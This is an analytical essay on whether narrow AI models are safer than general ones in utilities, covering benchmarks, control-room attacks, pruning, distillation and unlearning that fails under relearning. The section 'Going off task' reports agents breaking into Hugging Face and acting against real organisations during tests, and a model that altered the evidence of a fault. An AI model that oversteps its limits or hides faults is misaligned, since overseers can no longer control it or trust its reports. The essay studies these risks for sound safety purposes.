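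The researchers also removed the specialised tools from 30 of the harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 54 to 33 per cent, GPT-5.2 fell from 48 to 25 per cent, and every other model dropped too. As with the charging schedules, the models did worse because they lacked something specific to the energy business. No narrow model could take over the whole set of tasks, because an analyst works with legal documents, price data and financial models.

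Mistakes in a control room can be hard to reverse. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* analyses language models restarting a simulated nuclear reactor after a shutdown, a procedure of 26 steps and 66 control actions. Without any attack, a single model reached an average completion of 66 per cent over 100 trials, and a team of models with separate roles reached 78 per cent. The team structure removed some kinds of failure but introduced others that the single model never showed. Failures across the two set-ups included skipped verification steps.

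To show that extra abilities cause honest errors, an experiment would have to compare two models trained equally well for the same job and find that the one with extra abilities made more errors. None of these experiments made that comparison. Apart from the bug report, they show general models failing at what the job required.

### Manipulation through the model's inputs

An outsider without access to a plant's pumps may still be able to attack through the model that advises on them. *NRT-Bench (2026)* measures how often such attacks succeed in a simulated nuclear control room. A team of five language-model operators ran the plant while attackers tried to make it unsafe. A run ended as soon as the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, the conditions a reactor must maintain to stay safe. The outcome therefore depended on the state of the simulated plant rather than on anyone's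 interpretation of a transcript.

The researchers replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four leading models. Between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent of the sessions ended with the loss of a safety function, depending on the model. These rates are far too high for a reactor, even though they cover only deliberate attacks and don't measure how often a plant would have problems in ordinary service.

The models' failures barely overlapped. A third of the sessions defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four, so an operator who knew one model's weaknesses would know little about another's. Added defences also gave inconsistent results, with the same safeguard reducing successful attacks on one model and increasing them on another.

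Whether a misleading message exploits a surplus ability depends on the model's job. Control-room staff receive reports and requests in words, so a model that replaces them needs to understand language, and a message that misleads it exploits an ability the job requires. The bearing model at the pumping station takes in only sensor readings, so a persuasive message can't influence it. An outsider would have to falsify the readings, which requires first gaining access to the sensors or the control network.

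That safety gain is real, but it comes more from the kind of input the model takes than from what its weights contain. A small language model cut down to reactor procedures still reads text, so an outsider can try to mislead it that way. A general model that receives only numbers in fixed fields gives an outsider few ways to mislead it.

### Going off task

The strongest support for Premise 1 comes from models that go beyond their task. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that agents in one of the institute's cyber tests that month took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, with no evidence of resulting harm. Neither incident involved infrastructure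 control.

Conduct of this kind takes a wide range of skills, because an agent has to plan many steps ahead, write software and find its way around unfamiliar systems. A model that estimates the chance of failure from three sensor readings can do none of this, whatever its training has led it to favour. A utility worried that a model might work around its restrictions can therefore be more confident in one that lacks these skills than in one that has them and has so far behaved well.

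How much this matters for a waterworks is less certain. Both incidents arose in tests, and AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside them. The television plug case is closer to a utility's daily work because GPT-5 mini had a role that resembles plant supervision. It left the fault in place and changed the evidence of it, though it did not attack anything.

A narrow model can also pursue the wrong goal, and it does not need to plan or deceive to do so. Suppose a utility trains a small controller to keep the hilltop tank supplied at the lowest electricity cost. Power is expensive in the evening, so the controller learns to let the level sink to just above two metres every night. Its training score never counted the water that firefighters might need, so the tank may hold too little when there is a fire one evening. The controller knows only about pumps and prices, and it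 has done what its score rewarded. Drexler raised this difficulty about open-ended goals, and reducing what a model knows does not correct a badly chosen target.

### Theft and misuse

A thief who wants help with writing code has little reason to steal a utility's general model, because anyone can download one or pay for access to one. Seven of the nine models in the smart-home study are openly available. The utility's copy is worth stealing if fine-tuning has stored private records in its weights, such as the layout of the network or the settings of its protective equipment. A narrow model trained on the same records carries some of the same risk, which Hamann and colleagues acknowledged for the grid models they proposed.

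Misuse of an installed model is a bigger concern. A utility's office assistant may have access to the maintenance database, the staff directory and years of engineering documents. An intruder who takes over an employee's account could ask it which pumping stations have no backup supply and get a clear answer in seconds. The intruder would be using the same general skill at searching and summarising that staff rely on every day, so the assistant needs that skill for its job, though it wouldn't if it were installed only to monitor one bearing.

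None of the experiments described so far tests this route. Its importance depends heavily on what else the intruder can reach, since someone who already has access to the pump controls has little need to ask a chatbot about them.

### The valve that can only open and close

The main objection to premise 1 is that the most dangerous ability in a control system is usually the one the job requires. Suppose a utility puts a model in charge of the large valve that drains a reservoir above a town. The model is about as narrow as a model can be. It has learned only to map sensor readings to two outputs, open and close, and it cannot read a message, write code or reach the internet. It can still flood the town by opening the valve fully and leaving it open.

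Any of the four routes could lead to the valve opening that night. The model may misjudge an unusual pattern of rainfall, or an outsider may have falsified the level reading. The utility may have trained the model to avoid a high reservoir above all else, without scoring it on what happened to the streets below. Or an intruder may send the command to open the valve. None of these cases involves a surplus ability that narrowing could remove. The model needs to be able to open the valve to do the job it was installed for.

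Simple controls of this kind have caused trouble without any AI. In April 2025 hackers took over a dam at Bremanger in western Norway and opened a gate, releasing 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone stopped it (Adomaitis and Fouché, 2025, *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*). Norway's spy chief blamed Russian hackers, and Russia's embassy rejected the accusation. Nobody was hurt, and the danger was small because of the river's capacity, not the simplicity of the control. *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (WaterISAC, 2025) reports that the riverbed could have carried up to 20,000 litres a second.

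In December 2005, the pumps at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric storage plant in Missouri, kept filling a mountaintop reservoir that was already full. FERC (2020), the federal energy regulator, lists the causes: the level sensors had come loose from their supports and gave false readings, and the emergency probes sat higher than the lowest points of the reservoir wall, so water could spill over before the probes stopped the pumps. The wall failed and released about a billion gallons. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and injured his three children, according to *ENR's Equipment Failure Possible Cause of Missouri Dam Breach*. Like the controller at the hilltop tank, the relevant automatic control could do little more than run or stop the pumps.

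This objection refutes the idea that a narrow model is safe because it is narrow. It is weaker against premise 1, which only compares narrow models with general ones. A general model in charge of the same valve could flood the town in every way the two-output model could, and perhaps in others. Engineers can also list everything a two-output model might do wrong and fit an independent cut-out for each error, though they can put similar checks around a general model too.

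The objection changes the size of the benefit. Let G be the expected harm from a general model's mistakes at the job, N the expected harm from a narrow model's mistakes, and S the harm that surplus abilities add. The narrow model is safer only if N < G + S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model would flood the town five times in a thousand years through ordinary mistakes and once more through abilities it did not need. A narrow model that made ordinary mistakes twice as often would cause ten floods, compared with the general model's six. For a valve, where most of the danger comes from the job itself, a small difference in reliability can outweigh the entire benefit of eliminating S.

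The model's position matters for the same reason. A general model that drafts work orders in the office has far more abilities than the narrow model at the valve, but it is less dangerous because it has far less opportunity to cause a flood.

### Which routes narrowing closes

The benefit of narrowing depends on which kind of narrow model an operator buys. The table compares a domain-trained model that receives only sensor readings with a language model that a developer has cut down to one subject.

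| Route | Domain-trained model, sensor readings only | Cut-down language model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Mostly open: role drift goes, mistakes at the job remain | Mostly open |
| Manipulation | Closed to misleading text, open to false readings | Open for as long as the model reads text |
| Going off task | Closed where it takes planning or software skills, open where the target is badly chosen | Closed only if the removed abilities stay removed |
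| Theft or misuse | Closed to general misuse; private data and control of the equipment remain exposed | Depends on whether someone can restore the removed abilities |

Premise 1 is therefore true in a limited form. Surplus abilities give a model more ways to go off task and give outsiders more ways to mislead or misuse it. The false entry for the television plug is a modest example of this in a supervisory role. There is little evidence that surplus abilities make a model worse at its actual job. For the pump-bearing model, which only gives advice, these added risks may be a large part of the total danger, so a narrow model is attractive. For the valve, most of the danger would remain however narrow the model was, so the choice should depend first on which model is less likely to open the valve at the wrong time.

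## How a capable narrow model is made

A narrow model suits the valve above the town only if it does the job about as well as a general one. Premise 2 is that a developer can make such a model. Developers can train one from scratch on domain data, distill one from a general model, or prune a general model and retrain what remains.

### Training from scratch on the domain

An engineer building the pump-bearing model gathers old readings, marks those that came shortly before a failure, and sets aside two portions of the data, one for checking progress during training and one for the final test. She trains the model on the rest until it stops improving on the first portion, then runs it on the second.

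Researchers can easily set the test data aside in the wrong way. They usually cut a long recording of one bearing into many short windows. If windows from the same bearing end up in both the training and test data, the model can score well by recognising the bearing instead of the fault. *FreqCondNorm* (2026), which presents a maintenance model, cites earlier work that found this flaw in many widely cited results. Reported accuracies in the field often exceed 99 per cent, so a buyer should ask whether the model was tested on bearings that were not in its training data.

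The computing for a narrow model is usually cheap, but the data is harder to get. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) trained demand forecasters from scratch on about three and a half years of hourly records (about 31,000 readings per series). Many utilities have that much demand data, but a utility with a dozen well-kept pumps may have had only two or three bearing failures to train a model on.

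### Distilling from a general teacher

A developer distils a model by running the teacher on inputs from the target domain. The teacher gives a probability for every possible answer, and the student learns to match those probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and pointed out that much of the information is in the probabilities the teacher gives to unlikely answers.

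Suppose a teacher classifies a vibration reading and gives raw scores of 6 for a worn bearing, 2 for a misaligned shaft and 0 for a healthy machine. This formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pₐ = exp(zₐ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(z/τ)

Here zₐ is the raw score of answer a, the sum runs over all the answers, and τ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. The three probabilities are 98.0, 1.8 and 0.2 per cent at τ = 1, and 63, 23 and 14 per cent at τ = 4. The higher temperature makes it clearer that this reading looks more like a misaligned shaft than a healthy machine, and the student can learn from that resemblance as well as from the answer.

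The quantity that training reduces is the distillation loss:

L = τ² × Σ pₐ ln(pₐ/qₐ)

In this formula, pₐ is the teacher's probability for answer a and qₐ is the student's, both at the same temperature. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. An untrained student that gave each of the three answers a probability of one third would have a divergence of 0.19 at τ = 4, and so a loss of about 3.1. A higher temperature shrinks the adjustments to the student's weights by roughly 1/τ², and the factor τ² offsets this. Without it, if a developer also trained the student on known correct answers, changing the temperature would change how much the student learned from the teacher relative to those answers.

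Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was trained on the large one's probabilities instead, it made 74. They then repeated this training with every 3 removed from the small network's training images. After they adjusted a single number in its output layer, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model trained this way lacks an ability just because its training examples left that ability out.

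Distillation saves money only in some circumstances. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters (weights) to find out when. Distillation beat ordinary training if a teacher already existed or would serve several students, and if the student's training compute stayed below a threshold that rose with the student's size. If a developer had to train a teacher for only one student, training the student directly worked better. With enough data, ordinary training matched distillation. A stronger teacher could produce a worse student if the student could no longer imitate it closely.

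### Pruning a general model and retraining it

Pruning starts with a general model and a set of examples of the wanted task. The developer divides the weights into groups, for instance all the connections into and out of one unit, and gives each group a score:

S(g) = | E[ L(θ) − L(θ′) ] |

The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights, and θ′ for the same weights with group g deleted. L is the model's error on one example, E means the average over the examples, and the bars mean that only the size of the change counts. If the average error is 0.20 before any deletion, a group whose deletion raises it to 0.21 scores 0.01, and one whose deletion raises it to 0.35 scores 0.15. The developer deletes the lowest-scoring groups until the model is small enough, then trains it again on the wanted task to recover lost performance.

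Testing every group this way takes too long in a large model, so Michaud and colleagues also used a shortcut:

S(g) ≈ | Σ θᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ |

The sum is over every weight θᵢ in the group, and ∂L/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the average error changes as that weight changes. A single calculation gives these rates for all the weights in the model.

A pruned model starts with what the larger model learned, so the larger model's training can be counted as part of making it. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), removed half of it, and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. They compared the result with models of the same smaller design trained from scratch on either 50 billion tokens, to match the retraining alone, or 250 billion, to match the total. The figures are average accuracy over eight general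 tests, for three of the pruning methods.

| What the researchers removed | Pruned, then retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Channels within layers | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Single weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Pruning is good value for a developer who can download a general model free of charge, but its advantage over training from scratch shrinks as more of the model is removed. When Xu and colleagues removed about 81 per cent of the model, almost none of that advantage remained. Removing individual weights gave the best accuracy but little extra speed on ordinary hardware.

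Commercial developers combine the methods. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes cutting a language model from 56 billion parameters to 47 billion, then retraining it by distillation from the original on 63 billion tokens. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes alternating the two steps to produce successively smaller models. All of these models were meant to remain general, so although they are evidence that smaller models can be capable, they provide little evidence about whether a developer can keep one ability and drop the rest.

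### A skill built from simpler skills

Michaud and colleagues first studied whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. They invented a puzzle in which some skills build on others.

The puzzle uses parity, which means whether a count is odd or even. Each example is a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits select a task, and each task has a fixed set of positions in the string. The correct answer is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 if they hold an even number. The network is given only strings and answers, so it has to learn which positions matter.

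A small version that can be done by hand uses the eight-digit string 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 and two simple tasks. Task A uses positions 1, 3 and 6, and task B uses positions 2, 4 and 5. Turning on both tasks' switches selects the compound task, which uses all six positions.

| Task | Digits at its positions | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |

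Somebody who has already solved A and B does not need to look at the six digits again. The two answers are 0 and 1, which contain an odd number of ones, so the compound answer is 1. This always works because the sum of two counts is odd when exactly one of them is odd, and even otherwise.

Without the simple tasks, the compound task is much harder to learn, because training works by small improvements and partial knowledge of the compound task produces hardly any. A learner that had found five of the six positions would still be right only half the time, since the sixth digit can flip the answer.

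The main experiment used a string of 64 digits and four simple tasks, each depending on four positions, so the compound task depended on 16. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16. The researchers trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the compound one, and 27 learned the compound task within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on the compound task alone, and none learned it within the same limit.

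The successful networks, which had two hidden layers between input and output, typically needed no more than 200 million examples. Only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the compound task from the mixture, and they took longer. This fits the idea that one layer works out the simple answers and the next combines them, as in the worked example.

If some industrial skills have the same structure, a developer who collected data only on the final task might never get a good model, however narrow the job. Michaud and colleagues caution that the puzzle is "fairly contrived" and that nobody knows how strong the effect is in practice. They point out that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad collection of text. A bearing model probably doesn't either, because vibration readings taken shortly before a failure differ from normal ones in ways that a small network can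 learn gradually.

### Digits, Python code and random deletions

The researchers next compared the three routes on two more natural tasks. One was recognising even handwritten digits, for which they started from a network that read all ten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. They required every small model to reach 97 per cent on the even digits and recorded how many hidden units and training examples it needed. Pruning required fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch at a given size. It also produced smaller models that met the target, since the other two methods could not reliably reach 97 per cent with fewer than 25 hidden units.

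The second task was predicting the next token in Python code. They pruned a language model with about a billion parameters and retrained it on code. They also trained new models from scratch on code and distilled others from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. For a given size and amount of code, the pruned models had clearly lower error. However, this comparison counts only the new data. The pruned models had already learned from a huge body of text, while the distilled models started from random weights. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that much of pruning's lead would disappear if the earlier training counted too. A utility that downloads its starting model can reasonably ignore the earlier training.

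To check the scoring, Michaud and colleagues deleted parts of the language model at random and compared the outcome with deleting the parts that the shortcut formula rated least relevant to Python. The random deletions did more damage at first. Surprisingly, the two models performed almost identically after a few thousand steps of retraining, with errors of about 1.30 and 1.301 in one comparison.

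This is probably because the model's skill at Python is spread over many units, most of which also serve other skills. If the skill sat in a few separate units, random deletion would have destroyed some of them, while deletion guided by the score would have spared them. The shortcut may also explain part of the result. Its correlation with the full score was 0.80 for single units but only 0.05 for the channels that carry information between layers, so some of the deletions that were meant to be informed were close to random.

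This helps with premise 2, because a developer does not need to find exactly the right parts to keep. But it also makes it harder to remove an unwanted skill by deleting the units that hold it. The researchers saw this difficulty on a small scale in the parity networks. They trained some of the networks on two separate families of tasks, then pruned as hard as they could while keeping one family's compound task. In many networks, a little retraining also brought back part of the unwanted family's compound task, though the outcome varied between networks.

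An extra training step worked better on the network the researchers examined most closely. They trained the network further on the wanted task and penalised the size of each group of weights, which pushed whole groups towards zero. They could then delete more of the network, and could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not run the equivalent check on the digit and Python models. They did not measure whether the pruned Python model could still write an email or answer questions about chemistry, so the experiments show that it was small and good at Python but not that it was narrow. They add that their pruning method was simple and that they did not fully tune the language-model training. They also leave open whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills, which a developer could in principle take apart, or relies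 on one common method of reasoning, which would make strong narrow models hard to extract.

### Which tasks need broad training

Some control tasks need no trained model. *Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models that a plant could run on its own computers with long-established methods for choosing a controller's settings. On a single loop in a simulated chemical reactor, a classical procedure had a tracking error of 0.106 and the language model 0.162. On a set of water tanks where each pump mainly affected the other pump's level, the classical procedures that treated each loop separately failed. A language model's proposal scored 12.0 after a numerical optimiser refined it, where lower is better. An older method, which fits the controller to data from one experiment, scored 11.1 after the same refinement. But *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an earlier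 experiment in which a general model ran a building's heating and cooling about as well as a controller trained for the purpose.

Fault-diagnosis models benefit from varied training data, but only from within their own field. *YOTOnet* (2026) reports training a bearing-fault model on public datasets and testing it on datasets it had not seen. Its F1 score, which falls with missed faults and false alarms and is 1 at best, rose from 0.53 with one training dataset to 0.71 with four. With 256 labelled samples from the target machines, it reached 0.99, though that score may be inflated if the same bearings appeared in training and testing. The rise from one dataset to four suggests that a utility with few failures of its own could start with data from other owners' bearings and add local readings.

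For forecasting, the evidence favours training on much broader data. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 54 energy datasets, including demand, prices, and wind and solar output. Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on series from many fields, had a median error of 0.472 without training on the datasets. The researchers also trained and tuned two standard methods for each dataset, and these had higher median errors, 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for random forest. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a single series often made it worse, raising its median error to 0.599.

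Za'ter and Hodge (2026) judged untuned models less favourably in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, which tested an older group of them on data from the Texas grid. The table shows the average error, in per cent, of day-ahead demand forecasts by the best model of each kind.

| Local training data | Pretrained on many fields | Trained from scratch |
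|---|---|---|
| None | 7.77 | – |
| 20% | 5.08 | 6.42 |
| All | 2.82 | 3.09 |
| All, tested on zones left out of training | 3.03 | 3.71 |

The authors consider the untuned models too inaccurate for grid operations. Pretraining helped most where local data was scarce. With a full record, a model trained from scratch came close to the pretrained models and sometimes beat them. In Kaljevic and colleagues' New England tests, a fine-tuned Chronos-2 given the correct weather in advance had an error of 1.67 per cent, against 1.91 for TimesNet, a model trained from scratch. When the researchers added random errors to the weather, about as large as a simple statistical forecast would make, TimesNet had the lower error, at 2.19 per cent against 2.46 for Chronos-2.

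Chronos-2 has just 120 million parameters and, like the multi-industry forecaster described earlier, can only continue series of numbers, so its breadth adds little safety risk for a utility.

Jobs that involve text are different because the model has to understand language before it can learn the job. Specialising such a model can be quick. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model in six minutes on one consumer graphics card to write reports on machine faults. The fine-tuned model invented no quantities in 200 reports and was more faithful to the data than the same base model with detailed instructions. In *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025), a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model was better than two general language models at editing the computer model of a distribution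 grid. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) reports that another model of that size improved on most energy questions, though only relative to its own untuned version.

These models are capable, cheap and specialised, but topic-bound. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) is unusual in also measuring how much general knowledge remained after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on industrial reports raised its score on a Panasonic test set from about 47 to 63 per cent. Two fine-tuned versions lost only 0.05 and 1.26 percentage points on a broad test of general knowledge.

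Designing a controller for unfamiliar machinery falls between these cases. In *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 132 simulated systems with up to six moving parts. GPT-5.5 designed a working controller 94.8 per cent of the time, and the weakest of six general models did so 50 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run beside a machine, on GPT-5.5's written output for 599 tuning problems, rather than training it to match GPT-5.5's probabilities.

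A student model trained only on the teacher's answers worked on simple systems but failed on complicated ones. Another student, also trained on the written reasoning behind each answer, succeeded 54 to 69 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of moving parts. On a real robotic arm, it hit the target in all three trials, while the answers-only student did so in one. The student trained on reasoning still performed much worse than its teacher, even though it had ten attempts per problem to the teacher's three and a looser definition of success. As in the parity puzzle, the intermediate steps made the difference, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

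A utility can therefore get a good narrow model for monitoring a bearing, forecasting demand or running a well-understood control loop without starting from a model that is general in the ordinary sense. Broad training is plausibly necessary where the job keeps changing or involves language, such as interpreting a technician's note, following an emergency procedure or restoring a plant after an unfamiliar fault. For that work a developer has to start from a general model and remove some of its abilities, so the safety case depends on whether those abilities stay removed.

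## Why unlearned abilities come back

Suppose a utility wants a language model that can read technicians' notes at the pumping station but cannot help anyone break into the pump controller. A supplier takes a general model, applies unlearning to material on hacking, and shows that the model now fails an exam on the subject. With most of the unlearning methods that researchers tested in 2026, a short round of further training brought back much of the lost ability. This contradicts premise 3, that the skill will not return.

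### Suppression and removal

Unlearning suppresses an ability if the model stops showing it while the weights still hold most of it. Unlearning removes the ability only if the model would need about as much training to regain it as to learn it for the first time.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, state a stricter version in mathematical terms. Let A be a model that a developer trained on everything and then unlearned, and B a model trained on everything except the unwanted material. Training involves chance, so each procedure could end in many different sets of weights. For any collection S of possible weights, the definition requires:

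P(A in S) ≤ e^ε × P(B in S) + ζ

The same must hold with A and B swapped. If ε and ζ are both zero, nobody could tell from the weights which procedure produced the model. If ε is 0.1 and ζ is zero, any outcome is at most about 11 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other. Developers can rarely check this for a large language model, because producing B means training the model again.

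Tests of unlearning usually check a model's behaviour, which cannot show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. On questions with four options, a model that lacks the knowledge scores about 25 per cent by chance, and a model that still computes the right answer internally but no longer outputs it can score the same.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, studied Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the answers to biology questions from the numbers that the model's middle layers compute. Before unlearning, the probe was right more than 76 per cent of the time. They then applied gradient ascent, an unlearning method that reverses ordinary training on the unwanted material. Afterwards, the model answered only 38.9 per cent of the questions correctly, but the probe was still right about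 67 per cent of the time.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a level between suppression and true forgetting, where unlearning has weakened the internal traces of the knowledge without erasing them. According to the paper, true forgetting is the minimum useful defence for hazardous knowledge, and none of the three families of methods it reviews achieves it.

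### Three unlearning methods

Each of the following methods adjusts the weights to minimize a quantity L. L has one part for the material to forget and another for the material to retain, and α sets the balance between them. E is again the average over the examples, and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to text y after text x.

Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less likely and the retained text more likely:

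L = E_forget[ln π(y|x)] − α E_retain[ln π(y|x)]

If the model gives an unwanted answer a probability of 0.5, the logarithm of that probability is −0.69. At 0.01 it is −4.6, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep changing the weights, and damaging the model, long after the answer has stopped appearing. Gradient ascent uses only the first part.

Entropy maximisation makes the model unsure instead of wrong:

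L = −E_forget[H(x)] − α E_retain[ln π(y|x)], where H(x) = −Σ p ln p

The sum in H covers every possible next token, each with probability p. With four possible answers, a model that gives one of them 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each has an entropy H of 0.17. A model that gives each answer 25 per cent has the highest possible entropy, 1.39, so this method has a natural stopping point.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a middle layer instead of the output. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, give its objective as:

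L = E_forget[‖h(x) − c·u‖²] + α E_retain[‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that the layer computes for text x, and h₀(x) is the same list before unlearning. The direction u is random, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The first part pushes the layer's response to unwanted text towards this meaningless target, so the later layers receive little useful information. The second part keeps the layer's response to all other text close to h₀(x).

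This can have side effects for a utility. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* that a model trained with RMU to unlearn biology and hacking produced gibberish in response to a small share of ordinary requests, mostly ones that mentioned viruses, hacking or cyber security. A model at a pumping station may well have to read security bulletins, which could trigger the same failure.

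None of the three objectives includes a term for how hard the ability would be to relearn, so a developer can minimise any of them by suppressing the ability, that is, by changing how the model currently responds.

### How a relearning test works

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on a small amount of the removed material and measure how fast the ability returns. Recovery is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, because a model trained on the answers to an exam will pass it whether or not its weights already encoded the material.

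In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) follow a 2024 procedure for testing whether fine-tuning teaches a model the removed facts again or recovers them from its weights. They split the facts into groups of 80 and 20 per cent, chosen so that knowing one group helps as little as possible with the other. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model on the larger one, and test it on the smaller one. If the score on the smaller group jumps, the weights must still have held those facts, because the fine-tuning did not teach them.

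The share recovered is a convenient summary:

R = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) ÷ (score before unlearning − score after unlearning)

R is 0 if nothing came back and 1 if everything did.

Unlearning that ruins a model can look durable on this measure because nothing is left to recover, so researchers also report accuracy on material the model was meant to retain. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) illustrates this with unlearned versions of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, tested on biology and hacking questions. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points after relearning. Some other versions regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed.

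### What came back in 2026

In a 2024 evaluation, Deeb and Roger recovered more than 88 per cent of the supposedly removed knowledge, according to Xiao and colleagues. Newer methods make recovery slower, some of them much slower.

Das and Roy tested four unlearning methods on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose multiple-choice questions stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 100 biology examples for up to 100 steps, training only a small set of added weights. Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B scored 64.8 per cent on the biology questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

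| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps | Share recovered after 100 steps | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 99 | 87.4 |
| Gradient difference | 40.7 | 58.2 | 64.1 | 97 | 91.2 |
| Representation-based | 42.3 | 55.6 | 63.8 | 96 | 94.0 |
| LOCUS, the authors' method | 37.8 | 44.5 | 58.4 | 76 | 95.8 |

Gradient ascent had lowered the model's score by 25.9 percentage points, and 25 steps of fine-tuning restored 22.1 of those points, about 85 per cent. The share restored was 86 per cent for Gemma-3-4B and 82 per cent for Phi-4-mini, two smaller models from other developers.

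LOCUS first finds the parts of the model that matter most for the unwanted answers by swapping internal numbers between pairs of harmful and harmless questions and seeing which swaps change the result. It then edits only those parts, in ways that disturb other tasks as little as possible. The model regained only a quarter of the lost score after 25 steps, but three quarters after 100. Das and Roy call this "delayed rather than prevented" recovery.

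In LOCUS, the linear probe's accuracy in the edited layers fell to about 31.5 per cent, close to guessing, yet most of the ability came back within 100 steps. A low reading does not establish removal, because a linear probe can find only information that the layer stores in a simple form. Some of the regained score may be new learning from the 100 examples, since Das and Roy did not run the same fine-tuning on a model that had never known the material. But new learning alone seems unlikely to have returned three different models almost exactly to their original scores.

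McKinney and colleagues approached the problem through the size and direction of each change to the weights. Their method takes what mathematicians call a Gauss-Newton step:

θ_new = θ + η G⁻¹ ∇L_F(θ)

θ again stands for the weights, and ∇L_F(θ) is the direction that raises the error on the unwanted material fastest. G measures how much a change in each direction would disturb the model's output on retained text, so multiplying ∇L_F(θ) by the inverse of G makes the step longer in directions that disturb that output less. The number η sets the overall step size.

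On Zephyr-7B, another open model, this cut the WMDP biology score from 64.3 to 30.1 per cent, while a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.4 to 57.2. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps, along with versions unlearned with RMU and a third method, ELM. Nearly all of the biology score returned with all three methods.

A developer can partly remove the returned ability by saving the change that unlearning made to each weight and adding it again after later training. If unlearning lowered a weight by 0.06 and fine-tuning then moved that weight to 0.53, the developer resets it to 0.47. This partly restored the unlearning, even in models trained directly on the unwanted material, and it worked better with the Gauss-Newton method than with the other two. It needs no new unlearning run, so a utility could do it after every update. The utility would also have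 to check that the correction had not damaged what the model learned from the update.

### Why relearning is so quick

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation. A layer's response to a text is a list of thousands of numbers, which tend to rise and fall together in a few main patterns that the researchers call the dominant components. These are common to many texts, while numerous minor components reflect what is particular to each text.

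Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, because that is where a small adjustment affects the most unwanted text at once. The same property makes them easy to restore, since almost any related text pushes them back. In the experiments, relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change in the dominant components and much less in the minor ones. The researchers derive an approximate formula for the share reversed after T steps:

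share ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

Here σ² is the variation that a component accounts for, and c is a constant. In a hypothetical case where cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one, 30 steps of relearning would reverse 95 per cent of the change in the dominant component and 3 per cent in the minor one.

The remedy is to remove the dominant components from the calculation before unlearning starts, which forces the changes into the minor ones. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's hacking questions, the part of the benchmark most relevant to a utility. "MLP Breaking" is an existing method that drives part of each layer's output away from its original direction, and "CIR" is an existing filter that keeps the changes from disturbing unrelated text.

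| Method | General knowledge (%) | Hacking score after unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
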